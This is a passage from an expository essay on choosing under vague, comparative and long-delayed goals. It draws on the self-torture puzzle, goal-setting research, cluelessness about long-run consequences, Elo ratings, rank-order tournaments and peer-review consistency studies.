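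Budolfson (2024) explains in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* that another $10,000 is worth less to someone who is already rich, while every setting adds pain, so at some point the added pain outweighs the added money. As a made-up example, suppose the pain of each setting takes away one unit of value, and *n* payments are worth 20√*n* units. The wearer's net gain is then 20√*n* − *n*, which peaks at 100 units at setting 100, returns to zero at setting 400 and falls to about −368 at setting 1,000. Economists reason the same way about pollution when they look for the point beyond which more output is no longer worth the extra harm.

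Tenenbaum and Raffman object that this works only for harms that build up. Suppose instead that each cigarette carries an independent one-in-100,000 chance of starting a fatal cancer. Someone who smokes twenty a day for 27 years takes that chance about 197,000 times, which gives them roughly an 86% chance of getting the disease. Every cigarette offers the same pleasure at the same risk, so if one is worth smoking, they all are. Under standard theory, this person can then rationally smoke only every cigarette or none, whereas Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is clearly reasonable to smoke a few and stop. Their argument relies on the pleasure never fading. If a smoker enjoys the thousandth cigarette less than the first, standard theory could also give them a point at which to stop.

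Single choices are a harder problem for the standard view. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as one of the device's settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. It seems permissible for him to accept, and perhaps he should, whichever setting his pain matches. Budolfson describes a similar case in which the wearer starts at the best setting, knows it, and can move up only once. In the formula above, moving from 100 to 101 loses about a four-hundredth of a unit. By the theory, the move is still a mistake, but the loss is trivial, which makes the verdict easier to accept. However, the theory doesn't explain why taking the money seems so clearly right.

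Even if there is a best setting, the wearer probably can't find it. Budolfson argues that trying out a pain doesn't show the wearer what it would be like to live with it, or how that would compare with having more money than they have ever had.

### Projects that no single act can ruin

Tenenbaum and Raffman give up the search for a best setting. They think the self-torturer is in the same position as anyone with a *vague project*, such as writing a book. A writer may wonder whether to read one more newspaper article before going back to work. Neither that article nor the next will prevent the writer from finishing the book, but a writer who takes every such break will never finish.

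Having many interchangeable chances is different. Someone who wants to buy milk on the way home can walk past six of the seven shops that sell it, but then has to stop at the seventh. The writer never reaches a last chance like this, so writing never becomes necessary at any particular moment, and no particular failure to write is the mistake.

Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of action can be irrational even though no single act in it is. They call this *top-down irrationality*. A vague project requires a person to do enough over the whole period, but at particular moments it only permits them to work on it, even when they would rather do something else. The self-torturer has two such projects, making enough money and leading a life relatively free of pain. The self-torturer needs to accept some payments for the first and refuse some for the second, and any stopping point that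 satisfies both well enough will do. Barry's injection isn't part of a series, so the project of a pain-free life doesn't permit him to refuse the money.

Some critics doubt that people have vague projects at all. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague, and that it would be strange for an author to aim at some vague level of sufficiency. An author might simply want a better book sooner, in which case each wasted hour does a little harm and there is no threshold. This describes polishing a finished draft well, but it is less convincing about finishing one, because half a book is usually worth much less than half the value of a whole book.

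Elson makes a different objection in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. If vague projects only produce more examples of the heap paradox, they give us no special reason to revise the theory of rational choice. Elson argues that the case for revision fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer.

The account also offers little help to someone who doesn't know when to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman compare the wearer to a person who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. Another second of browsing never matters, yet people generally stop in time without any special technique. But people who regularly miss their deadlines may need a rule.

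### Plans and categories

Quinn's solution was to choose a reasonable stopping point before starting and keep to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman defended a version of this. A wearer who planned to stop at 25 but feels like going on should consider that, if they break this resolution, they have little reason to expect to keep another, so they will probably go all the way to 1,000 and regret it.

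Tenenbaum and Raffman see no reason why a rational wearer would keep going step after step. Someone who plans to stop at 25 and stops at 26 has more money and a pain they can't distinguish from the planned one, so it is hard to say what they did wrong. Passing the planned point needn't be a mistake, but at 26 the wearer will face the same argument for going on to 27, and Bratman's advice is sensible for anyone who doubts that they would resist it. White (2017) considers both the plan-based approach and Tenenbaum and Raffman's approach incomplete. A plan also has to allow for what the wearer learns. If the pain is easier to live with than expected, that is a reason to revise the plan, whereas the thought that one more step makes no difference was already available when the plan was made.

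In *Choosing Well*, Andreou (2023) accepts that a rational person can have cyclic preferences, but notes that people also sort options into categories, such as terrible, good and great, as well as comparing them. Andreou's rule is that the wearer should never end up in a lower category than they could have reached. Like Quinn, Andreou requires the wearer to stop at some setting even though they prefer the next one. Quinn's plan picks a single setting in advance, while Andreou's rule excludes 1,000 but doesn't determine whether to stop at 100 or 101, because the categories have vague edges.

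Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, argues that the wearer may not need the categories. They can instead use a rule for choosing among options that form a cycle, as long as they apply it to the whole series rather than one week at a time. Option A *covers* option B if the wearer prefers A to B and to everything that B beats. The rule forbids covered options. Setting 50, for instance, covers setting 1,000, because the wearer prefers 50 to 1,000 and also to 999, which 1,000 beats. At least one option is always uncovered, and Thoma expects the uncovered settings to be among those that Andreou would call good or great. The rule neatly avoids disaster using comparisons alone, but it may still leave several settings to choose from.

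### Stipulating a sharp line

A person or an institution can replace a vague boundary with an exact one, as officials do when they count people as adults from their eighteenth birthday or as poor below a certain income. Clerks can then apply the same test from year to year. An exact line also counters the thought that one more step makes no difference, because a step across the line breaks the rule.

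We can't judge a sharp line for a vague goal by whether it is true, since no fact about ordinary usage determines exactly where it belongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging it by its simplicity, its usefulness and how much of ordinary usage it preserves. A council that counts a three-month gain in reading as success has drawn its line among the borderline cases. If it counted a one-week gain, it would be calling something a success that almost everyone regards as a failure.

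The exact position of the line remains arbitrary, because any reason for requiring three months is about as good a reason for requiring three months less a day. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh proposed that the self-torturer pick a number at random from a region that is clearly safe. The formula shows why this can be rational. Stopping anywhere between settings 90 and 110 keeps the net gain above 99.7 units, against a maximum of 100, so the choice within that range hardly matters. A wearer who sets no line may end up at −368.

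Arbitrary lines are harder to defend when small differences near them have large consequences. A college may need a cut-off to fill its places, but if it admits applicants with 60 marks and rejects those with 59, the rejected applicants can fairly complain that the difference in treatment is much bigger than the difference in merit.

Simon's house seller set a threshold of this kind. Simon called the approach *satisficing*, which means taking an option that meets a set threshold instead of looking for the best one. The seller could sensibly adjust the threshold along the way, because each offer carried some information about what buyers would pay. The self-torturer gets no such guidance, because every payment arrives as promised. A wearer who raises their threshold whenever they meet it easily will therefore raise it all the way to setting 1,000.

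The threshold therefore has to come from outside the series. A wearer who owes $300,000 on a house has a reason to stop at setting 30, because paying off the debt is a separate goal that requires an exact amount. A wearer who wants enough money for a comfortable retirement has no such stopping point, because that goal is also vague.

### Whether sharper goals improve performance

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham built a theory around the claim that people do better when given specific, difficult goals than when told to do their best. In a typical experiment, researchers give some participants a demanding figure to reach, tell the others to do their best, and compare the results. Mento, Steel and Karren, in *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance*, pooled mainly published studies from 1966 to 1984. They found strong evidence that people perform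 better with hard goals than with easy ones, and better with specific hard goals than with general goals, "do best" instructions or no goal.

In the second comparison, a participant who has to solve forty problems in an hour has a more precise goal than one who has to do their best, but probably also a more demanding one. People told to do their best decide for themselves when they have done enough, and they may settle for less than the experimenter would have asked. So the experiments show that a demanding numerical target works better than a vague instruction, but not how much of the improvement comes from precision.

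Research on sport gives more reason for doubt. *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport* reviews 27 studies and expresses their results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely performances vary. Specific goals improved performance by 0.37 and non-specific goals by 0.72, a difference that was not statistically significant. What the goal was about seemed to matter more. Process goals, which concern how to carry out an action, had an effect of 1.36, compared with 0.44 for goals about reaching a standard of performance and 0.09 for goals about an outcome such as winning. A process goal can be specific, as when a swimmer tries to breathe every third stroke, so these figures don't favour vagueness itself, but they do suggest that a specific goal can target the wrong thing.

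Creative work is another likely exception. In *SMART goals are no more effective for creative performance than do-your-best goals*, Pietsch, Riddell and colleagues tested the popular advice that goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and timed. People given such goals performed no more creatively than people told to do their best or people given open goals, which invite exploration. This fits Reitman's observation that the composer of the fugue discovered many of the requirements only while writing. *New Directions in Goal-Setting Theory* covers related cases, including conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect of goals, and learning goals, which direct people to find out how to do a task.

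In *Goals gone wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) argued more broadly that managers prescribe goals far too freely. They said goals can lead people to neglect whatever the goals leave out, take different risks, behave less ethically and learn less. Locke and Latham replied in the same journal, accusing the critics of poor scholarship, and the critics answered with *On good scholarship, goal setting, and scholars gone wild*.

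Both sides of this exchange could be largely right. An experiment that records only how many problems people solve can show that a target raises that number, but not what people neglected to reach it. If the council's pupils gain three months in reading, the council will have met its target, but it will have to check separately whether they still have time for orchestra.

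## Long-term goals: verdicts that come late or never

People may not learn whether a long-term goal has been met until after a decision is due. The consequences may also have no natural end, and people may change their standards while they wait. The council can test its pupils' reading every summer, but it has to set next year's budget decades before it could learn whether the school had prepared them for adult life. Even after thirty years the evidence would be incomplete, because former pupils would still be voting, running businesses and raising children. By then, parents may also want different things from a school.

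Rittel and Webber argued that planning problems have no ultimate test because the consequences of a plan are endless, and a bad effect that appears tomorrow may outweigh all the benefits so far. They also wrote that planners had long judged their work by its efficiency, but that by the early 1970s critics were applying a different standard, asking whether the benefits had gone to the right people.

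### When to call a life happy

Herodotus tells a story in which Croesus, the rich king of Lydia, expects the Athenian statesman Solon to call him the happiest of men. Solon refuses to call anyone happy before seeing how their life ends, and Croesus later loses a son and then the kingdom.

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, asked whether we should follow this advice. As DuBois (2014) explains in *Does Happiness Die With Us?*, Aristotle interpreted it in two ways. It might mean that people are happy once they are dead, which is absurd if happiness is an activity, as Aristotle thought. Or it might mean that we can safely call people happy only once they are dead and beyond misfortune. But then we could truthfully say that the dead had been happy, even though we could never truthfully have called them happy while they were happy.

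One way to address this problem is to distinguish when a judgement is true from when anyone can confirm it. A bridge that will stand for a century is already well built on the day it opens. Aristotle concluded that we may call living people happy if they act in accordance with complete virtue, have enough external goods and will go on this way throughout a complete life. He admitted that the future is obscure, so observers can have good grounds for this judgement but can't be certain of it. *Happiness and Death in Aristotle's Ethics* (2016) finds his reply to Solon somewhat ambiguous.

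Death doesn't fully settle the verdict on a life either, because a person's descendants may prosper or fail for generations. Aristotle thought it would be odd if the dead alternated between happy and wretched with their descendants' luck, but also odd if that luck made no difference to them. His compromise was that it does affect the dead, but never enough to make a happy person unhappy. Later events can therefore adjust the verdict on a life but can't reverse it. This is plausible for a life because, on Aristotle's view, happiness consists mainly in what the person does. But a school exists largely for its effects on other people, so its later effects can reverse an early verdict.

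### The Sydney Opera House

In 1957 the Danish architect Jørn Utzon won the competition to design an opera house for Sydney. The state government expected to spend the equivalent of 7 million Australian dollars and to open the building in January 1963. Utzon resigned in 1966 after disputes with the government over payment and the design, and other architects finished the interior. The building opened in October 1973, more than ten years late, and cost 102 million dollars. The project was a failure by its original budget and timetable, but UNESCO added the building to the World Heritage List in 2007, and it is now probably the best-known building in Australia.

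Both verdicts can be correct because they apply different criteria. The cost and opening date did not change after 1973, but people came to care less about them and learned how much the building would matter to the city. If the government had defined success in 1957 by cost and completion date, anyone could have checked the result, but the test would have missed most of what people now value. If it had instead asked for a symbol of Australia, nobody could have told in 1966 whether the work was succeeding.

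The building still falls short on some criteria. The main hall was originally meant to stage both concerts and opera, but the government later reserved it for concerts and moved opera to a smaller hall with a cramped orchestra pit. The building's later fame also does not prove that its critics in 1966 reasoned badly. Few projects that cost fourteen times their budget become landmarks, and the critics could not have known that this one would.

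### How much the future counts

Even a planner who could foresee every effect and when it would happen would have to decide how much a distant benefit counts compared with a near one. Economists usually set this weight with a discount rate. At a yearly rate *r*, a benefit that arrives in *t* years counts for 1/(1 + *r*)ᵗ of its size. At 3%, a benefit 100 years away counts for about 5% of its size, and at 1% for about 37%.

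Suppose a town can spend $200,000 now on a flood wall that will prevent $1 million of damage in exactly 100 years. At a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is worth about $52,000 today, so the town should not build the wall. At 1%, it is worth about $370,000, so the town should build it. Only the discount rate differs between the two calculations, so a specification of the problem must include the rate to determine which option is better.

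A common formula for the discount rate is *r* = *δ* + *ηg*. The term *g* is the rate at which people's consumption grows, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The term *δ* is the rate at which well-being counts for less merely because it comes later. If *η* is 1, growth of 1% and a *δ* of zero give a rate of 1%, while growth of 2% and a *δ* of 1% give 3%. Growth has to be forecast, but *δ* is largely a moral choice. Many philosophers think it should be zero, or just high enough to allow for the chance that nobody will be around to benefit.

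Discounting also helps with consequences that never end. A benefit of $1,000 a year forever is worth about $33,000 today at a discount rate of 3%, and $100,000 at 1%. Without discounting, $1,000 a year and $2,000 a year both add up to infinity, so the planner can't tell from the totals that $2,000 a year is better. But the calculation assumes that the planner knows what the future benefits will be.

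### Lenman's bandit

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we know almost nothing about the overall consequences of what we do. Shiller quotes his example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, a bandit called Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman called Angie. She turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler, so Richard's choice helped cause the deaths of millions. Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences alone determine whether it is right.

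The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the worry affects any moral theory on which consequences matter at all, even for trivial acts. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a tiny delay is likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who lives a different life and has different descendants.

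Some philosophers have replied that an act's effects fade like ripples on a pond. Greaves answers that the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation. Another reply is that the good and bad effects cancel out. They partly do, but the mathematics of random walks shows that the remainder tends to grow as effects accumulate. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total's average distance from zero will be about 80 units. That could easily exceed the value of helping one person across a road. Greaves therefore accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

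This needn't stop anyone from choosing, because a decision can depend on *expected* value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Helping the old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her could just as plausibly do the same. These possibilities cancel when the expected values are compared, which leaves the benefit of getting her safely across the road.

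Lenman objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. In its general form the principle contradicts itself. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, you might give "red" a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or one tenth, because you can think of ten colours. Greaves replies that this rules out only the unrestricted principle, and that people who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following their doctor's advice about medical test results. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves hasn't successfully separated the cases where the principle works from those where it doesn't.

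Shiller defends a version of the ripples reply on different grounds. If many events are genuinely a matter of chance, each act leaves open a vast number of possible futures. Shiller compares the generations between Richard and Hitler to shuffling cards. Putting the three of diamonds on top before a fair shuffle doesn't affect which card is likely to end up there. Sparing Angie made Hitler possible, but it may hardly have changed the chance that someone like Hitler would appear. This reply fails if the laws of nature leave nothing to chance, but Greaves's appeal to expected value would still work.

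Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that our ignorance is no more of a problem for consequentialism than scepticism is for the belief in a real world outside our minds. Slater suggests that consequentialists could accept that they rarely know which acts are right, since a theory can be true even if nobody can apply it. That may save the theory, but it doesn't help anyone who has to choose. They still lack a test they can run, which McCarthy required for a well-defined problem.

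### When the reasons don't cancel

Greaves thinks a different kind of case is harder. Charity evaluators have often recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets, largely because it prevents deaths among children under five. Saving these children also changes the size of the population, because they may grow up to have children and because parents may have fewer children when more of their children survive. There are serious arguments both for and against the view that a larger population would do good, including arguments that it would do harm. Foreign funding of health services might also make governments less likely to provide their own. These effects could be larger than the benefit to the children saved.

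Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*. There are specific reasons to think each option would have the better long-run results, but no clear way to weigh them. Arguments about overpopulation and underpopulation aren't symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they balance. Greaves tentatively suggests that a person in this position should hold a range of probabilities, some of which favour donating and some of which don't. Choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, yet most people make such choices without much distress. Greaves takes this as a sign either that donors worry too much or that philosophers haven't yet identified what bothers them.

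Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, tries to narrow the problem by asking how easily changed circumstances would break the link between an act and its effect. A light switch works whatever the weather, but the old lady's crossing leads to a particular child only if countless other things also happen. Friederich argues that remote effects with such fragile links are usually harmless for decision-making, and that the worry about charities with near-term aims can be reduced. Greaves has also suggested choosing projects directly for their long-run effects, but Friederich replies that those effects are inherently hard to predict, so such projects are prone to backfire.

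DiGiovanni (2026) goes further in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument*, concluding that impartial altruism, or concern for everyone who will ever live, never justifies preferring one act to another. Such a preference would require some idea of how we would rank the acts if we were ideally informed. DiGiovanni thinks our understanding is too coarse for that, though honesty and compassion can still guide us. A competition for critiques of this argument drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even someone who assigns ranges of probabilities can rule out some options. The entries didn't significantly change the judges' minds, but this is weak evidence that the argument holds, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

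*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing decisions on the effects we aren't clueless about and setting the others aside. A donor might then count the children protected from malaria and ignore any effect on the size of the population in 2200. The proposal favours near-term projects, but it can produce cyclic rankings like the self-torturer's. It also replaces the original criterion with one that people can apply, with no guarantee that the two will agree.

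### Which steps earned the result

A late verdict can be hard to learn from even when it is certain. The winner of a chess game knows the result but still has to work out which moves to repeat. Minsky called this the *credit-assignment problem*. If a task takes a million decisions, giving each one a millionth of the credit for success rewards the bad ones as much as the good ones. Minsky accepted that equal shares can work when the decisions are independent enough, but thought machines that assign credit this way could solve only easy problems.

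Minsky's example of a failure was a system that R. M. Friedberg designed to write computer programs. Given a simple task, such as checking whether two stored digits were both 1, it generated 64 instructions at random, ran them and recorded whether the answer was right. After each success, it became more likely to use the same instructions in the same places. It learned a few very simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky explained that the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, so rewarding individual instructions teaches the machine little. Friedberg's project had more success when the researchers divided a task into parts and solved them in order.

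Arthur Samuel's checkers program could learn something from every move, without waiting for the end of the game. At each move it scored the position directly, scored it again by looking several moves ahead, and used the difference between the two scores to correct its scoring method. Minsky saw a danger in letting machines reward themselves along the way, because their values might drift away from anything useful.

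Final results can be enough to learn from if there are plenty of them. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess from the results of tens of millions of games against itself. But it used those results to learn to estimate the likely winner from any position, and that estimate helped it choose its moves.

The town has one school and sees how each year group turns out only once. If former pupils are doing well at forty, the reading programme may be the reason, but so may a good head teacher or a new factory nearby. Minsky thought that complex problems require a definition of success "in some rich local sense", and the council needs one too. It could give a reading test a few months into the programme to pupils who are in it and similar pupils who aren't. The council would then have a result before the next budget and could link that result to a particular decision.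 It would still need evidence that better scores at eight go with better lives at forty.

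## Goals defined by rivals or by judges

The council can test its pupils before and after the reading programme to find out whether they improved. The tests won't show whether the council's school is now better than the one in the next town, which may have improved more, or whether it will satisfy the school inspectors, who apply their own standards. In both cases success depends on people the council doesn't control, so the result can change even if the school doesn't.

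### Winning without improving

Chess federations track a comparative goal with *Elo ratings*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A player's *expected score* in a game is their probability of winning plus half their probability of drawing. If player A's rating is *d* points above player B's, A's expected score is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

With a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so A's expected score is 1/1.56, or about 0.64. With a lead of 200 points, it is about 0.76. After the game, each player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and *K* is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. If *K* is 32, a player who is 100 points ahead gains about 12 points by winning and loses about 20 by losing. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

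The formula uses only the difference between the ratings. Adding 500 points to every player's rating therefore changes no prediction, and a rating of 2,000 has meaning only within its pool of players. Suppose everyone in a chess club takes lessons and improves, but their chances against one another stay the same. Their ratings within the club won't show the improvement. To detect it, they would need an outside comparison, such as games against another club or a set of chess problems with known solutions.

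School rankings have the same limitation. A school that rises from tenth to fifth in its region may have improved, or it may have stayed the same while five others declined.

### When no one is the best

A single list of ratings also assumes that results are roughly transitive. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in three games out of four. If all three meet equally often, they each win half their games and their ratings stay level, so the formula wrongly predicts an even contest for every pair. If A and C never meet, A's rating settles about 191 points above B's, and B's about 191 above C's. The formula then gives A a 90% chance of beating C, although the real chance is 25%. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that in games with such cycles, the players' final ratings generally depend on who plays whom.

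Knockout competitions can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Two of them play first, and the winner meets the third. If A and B start, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C start, B wins and then loses to A. Whoever sits out the first match becomes champion, so the draw decides the result.

*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) states that most real games combine a ranking with some cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) proposes giving each player more than one number, which can represent cycles but is harder to read as a ranking. Better measurement can't fully remove this difficulty, because when three players form a cycle, none of them is the best player until someone fixes a schedule of matches. A person's own criteria can form the same kind of cycle.

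### Paying people by rank

Comparisons can be useful even to someone who cares only about absolute results. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) compared two ways to pay workers. Under a piece rate, a worker earns a set amount for each unit of output. In a tournament, the firm fixes two prizes and gives the larger one to the worker who produces more, regardless of the margin. Output in their model is the sum of luck and skill, which the worker builds up at a cost. The employer sees the output but can't tell how much of it came from luck.

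Workers in a tournament build up skill because it raises their chance of winning. Their incentive depends on the gap between the prizes, while the overall size of the prizes affects only whether they enter. Suppose an extra unit of output is worth $10 to the firm and raises the worker's chance of winning by two percentage points. If the gap between the prizes is $500, the extra unit is worth 2% of $500 to the worker, or $10, the same as a piece rate would pay. If luck matters more, so that an extra unit adds only one percentage point, the gap has to be $1,000. Lazear and Rosen proved that when workers are neutral about risk, competition between firms leads to the same investment in skill under tournaments as under piece rates.

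"Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts" (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) uses pay based on rank to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although nobody's skills triple in a day. The president's salary can work as a prize that motivates everyone who hopes to win it. The paper also explains why salespeople, whose output is easy to count, are typically paid piece rates while executives compete for promotion. Finding out which of two people did better can be much cheaper than measuring how much either of them produced.

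Winning such a contest may be weak evidence of skill. In the basic model, the two workers are equally able and invest equally, so luck alone decides the winner and each has a 50% chance. The tournament gets both to build up their skills, but an employer would be mistaken to conclude that the winner is more skilled. The result is more informative when contestants differ in lasting ability.

Lazear and Rosen also found that a fixed standard could motivate workers as well as a rival could. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, by Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey, models workers who dislike risk and for whom some of the luck may affect everyone at once. A tournament between them works better than individual contracts if this shared luck varies enough, but worse if there is no shared luck.

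The same reasoning applies to schools. If this year's reading test was unusually hard, scores will fall everywhere, and comparing the school with its neighbour removes most of that effect. If the test was as hard as usual, the comparison mainly adds the neighbour's good or bad luck to the school's own. So the council may have a reason to look at the next town's scores even if it doesn't want to beat them.

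### Goods that only some people can have

Some goals are inherently comparative. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term *positional goods* for things whose value depends on how much other people have, or whose scarcity economic growth can't relieve. Examples include a top job and a quiet house with the best view in town. Hirsch compared the pursuit of such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

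Suppose a selective school has 100 places and admits the applicants with the highest marks. One family can improve its child's chances by paying for a tutor. If every family does so, there are still only 100 places, and the families have less money. Hiring a tutor may be good advice for each family separately but fail as a plan for all of them. The children may still learn something from the tutors, so education is only partly a positional good.

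In Lazear and Rosen's model, competition limits this kind of waste. If a firm sets its prizes too far apart, its workers invest too much, and a rival firm can attract them by offering a smaller gap. Families competing for school places usually lack this protection, because no employer sets the gap between getting in and missing out.

A comparative goal also needs a comparison group. A school might come fifth out of fifty in its region but last among the five schools whose pupils come from similarly well-off homes. Parents deciding where to live may care most about the schools within reach, while a council that wants to judge the teaching should look at schools with similar pupils. Until the council names the group, it has no definite way to test whether a school is "better than other schools". If every council in the region aims to be in the top half, half of them will fail however much their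 schools improve.

### Judges who discover and judges who decide

Many other goals depend on someone's judgement. Examiners pass or fail a thesis, a jury picks one design for a new library, a panel chooses which research proposals to fund, and a court decides a case. These verdicts can relate to success in two ways.

In a design competition, the jury's verdict constitutes success, because winning means being chosen by the jury. Critics can argue that another design deserved to win, but that doesn't change which design won. A chemist who tests whether a ring is gold, by contrast, is trying to detect a fact that doesn't depend on the test.

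Many judges both assess existing facts and create new ones through their decisions. A verdict can't change whether a defendant accused of theft took the money, but a conviction makes the defendant legally guilty unless a higher court overturns it. Robert Jackson, a justice of the United States Supreme Court, remarked in 1953 that the court was infallible only because it was final. Similarly, examiners can give a doctoral student a degree, but their decision doesn't affect whether the student's argument is sound. The student therefore has two goals, to write a good thesis and to pass, and achieving one usually, but not always, means achieving the other.

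Judges also have aims of their own. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, distinguish what society wants an evaluation to find, what the evaluator wants to find, and what it takes to pass. They imagine a law graduate from a modest background who takes golf lessons before applying to an elite firm, which values golf because it is associated with a privileged upbringing. The graduate passes the interview without having the background the firm wanted, but is a competent lawyer, which is what society wants the firm to look for. If we assumed the firm's aims were right, we would call the golf lessons cheating, but Laufer and colleagues suggest they may be a response to an unjust test.

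In some cases judges can't say what they are looking for until they have seen what people produce. *Evaluation of methods for exploring ill-defined problems* recommends comparing methods by having each participant apply one method to one problem. Outside judges then assess the solutions, using the whole set to learn about the problem. This makes sense if, as with Reitman's composer, some requirements emerge only when someone attempts a solution. But the verdict on one solution then depends on what the other participants thought of, so the goal becomes partly comparative.

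### Judges who predict other judges

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper contest in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A reader who wants to win should choose the faces they expect others to choose, knowing that the others are making the same calculation, rather than simply picking their own favourites. Keynes thought that professional investors often behaved like this, guessing what the market would soon think of a share rather than estimating what the business would earn.

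Suppose each reader chooses one face and expects everyone else to choose number 17. Number 17 is then the right choice for each of them. But number 58 would be right if everyone expected that instead, so any of the hundred faces could win. Even complete agreement among the readers may therefore be no evidence of which face is prettiest.

Reviewers of scientific papers have a milder version of this problem when they can see one another's scores. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) summarises several findings. At one language-technology conference, reviewers' final scores depended largely on their initial scores and on how far these were from other reviewers' scores. At another conference, disagreement fell by roughly 9–10% after authors replied. A randomised trial found no evidence that the person who opened the discussion had undue influence, so Huang thinks the reviewers were adjusting to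 one another. It is unclear from the scores alone whether good arguments persuaded them or they just wanted to fit in.

### How often judges agree

The best-known experiments on this took place at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. They reanalysed the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. The 2021 committees didn't know that a second committee was reading the same paper.

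| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one committee | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee didn't match | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, but most of that agreement was on rejections, because most papers are rejected. A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In 2021, the committees disagreed roughly one-third less often than if they had chosen at random.

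The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the papers for a talk or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary.

Researchers whose papers were duplicated knew about the experiment, and some replied carefully only to the committee that had given them higher scores. This could have added to the disagreement between the committees. But of the 50 papers whose authors commented only on the higher-scoring copy, just two were eventually accepted, so these cases can't explain much of it.

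Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,678 in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021 without any clear change in disagreement between committees. Huang looked for a later change at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, using public scores for more than 36,000 papers from 2017 to 2025. Huang's statistical model separates reviewers' shared view of a paper from their individual differences, then simulates two committees. The simulated disagreement was 20–25%, with no robust trend. When Huang tested the model against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it predicted 21.9% disagreement among papers that reached a decision. The true figure was 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates may be somewhat low.

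Reviewers in other fields don't seem to agree much more. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) examined reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, in subjects including physics, medicine and the social sciences. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, an independent reviewer agreed on the order 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

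For research grants, the largest recent evidence comes from Norway. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four funders. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. Averaging *k* independent reviews, each with reliability *r*, raises the reliability to *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The funders used an average of three to five reviews per application, which gave a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, they would need 8 to 14 reviews.

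Reliability can be low even when reviewers give similar scores. The Foundation Dam, one of the four funders, had the lowest reliability even though its reviewers' scores for the same application were the closest together. Its applications all received similar scores, so small differences of opinion were enough to change their order. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found no agreement about their quality. If the applications were similar in quality, even reviewers with the same standards could produce that result. But that wouldn't explain why the reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

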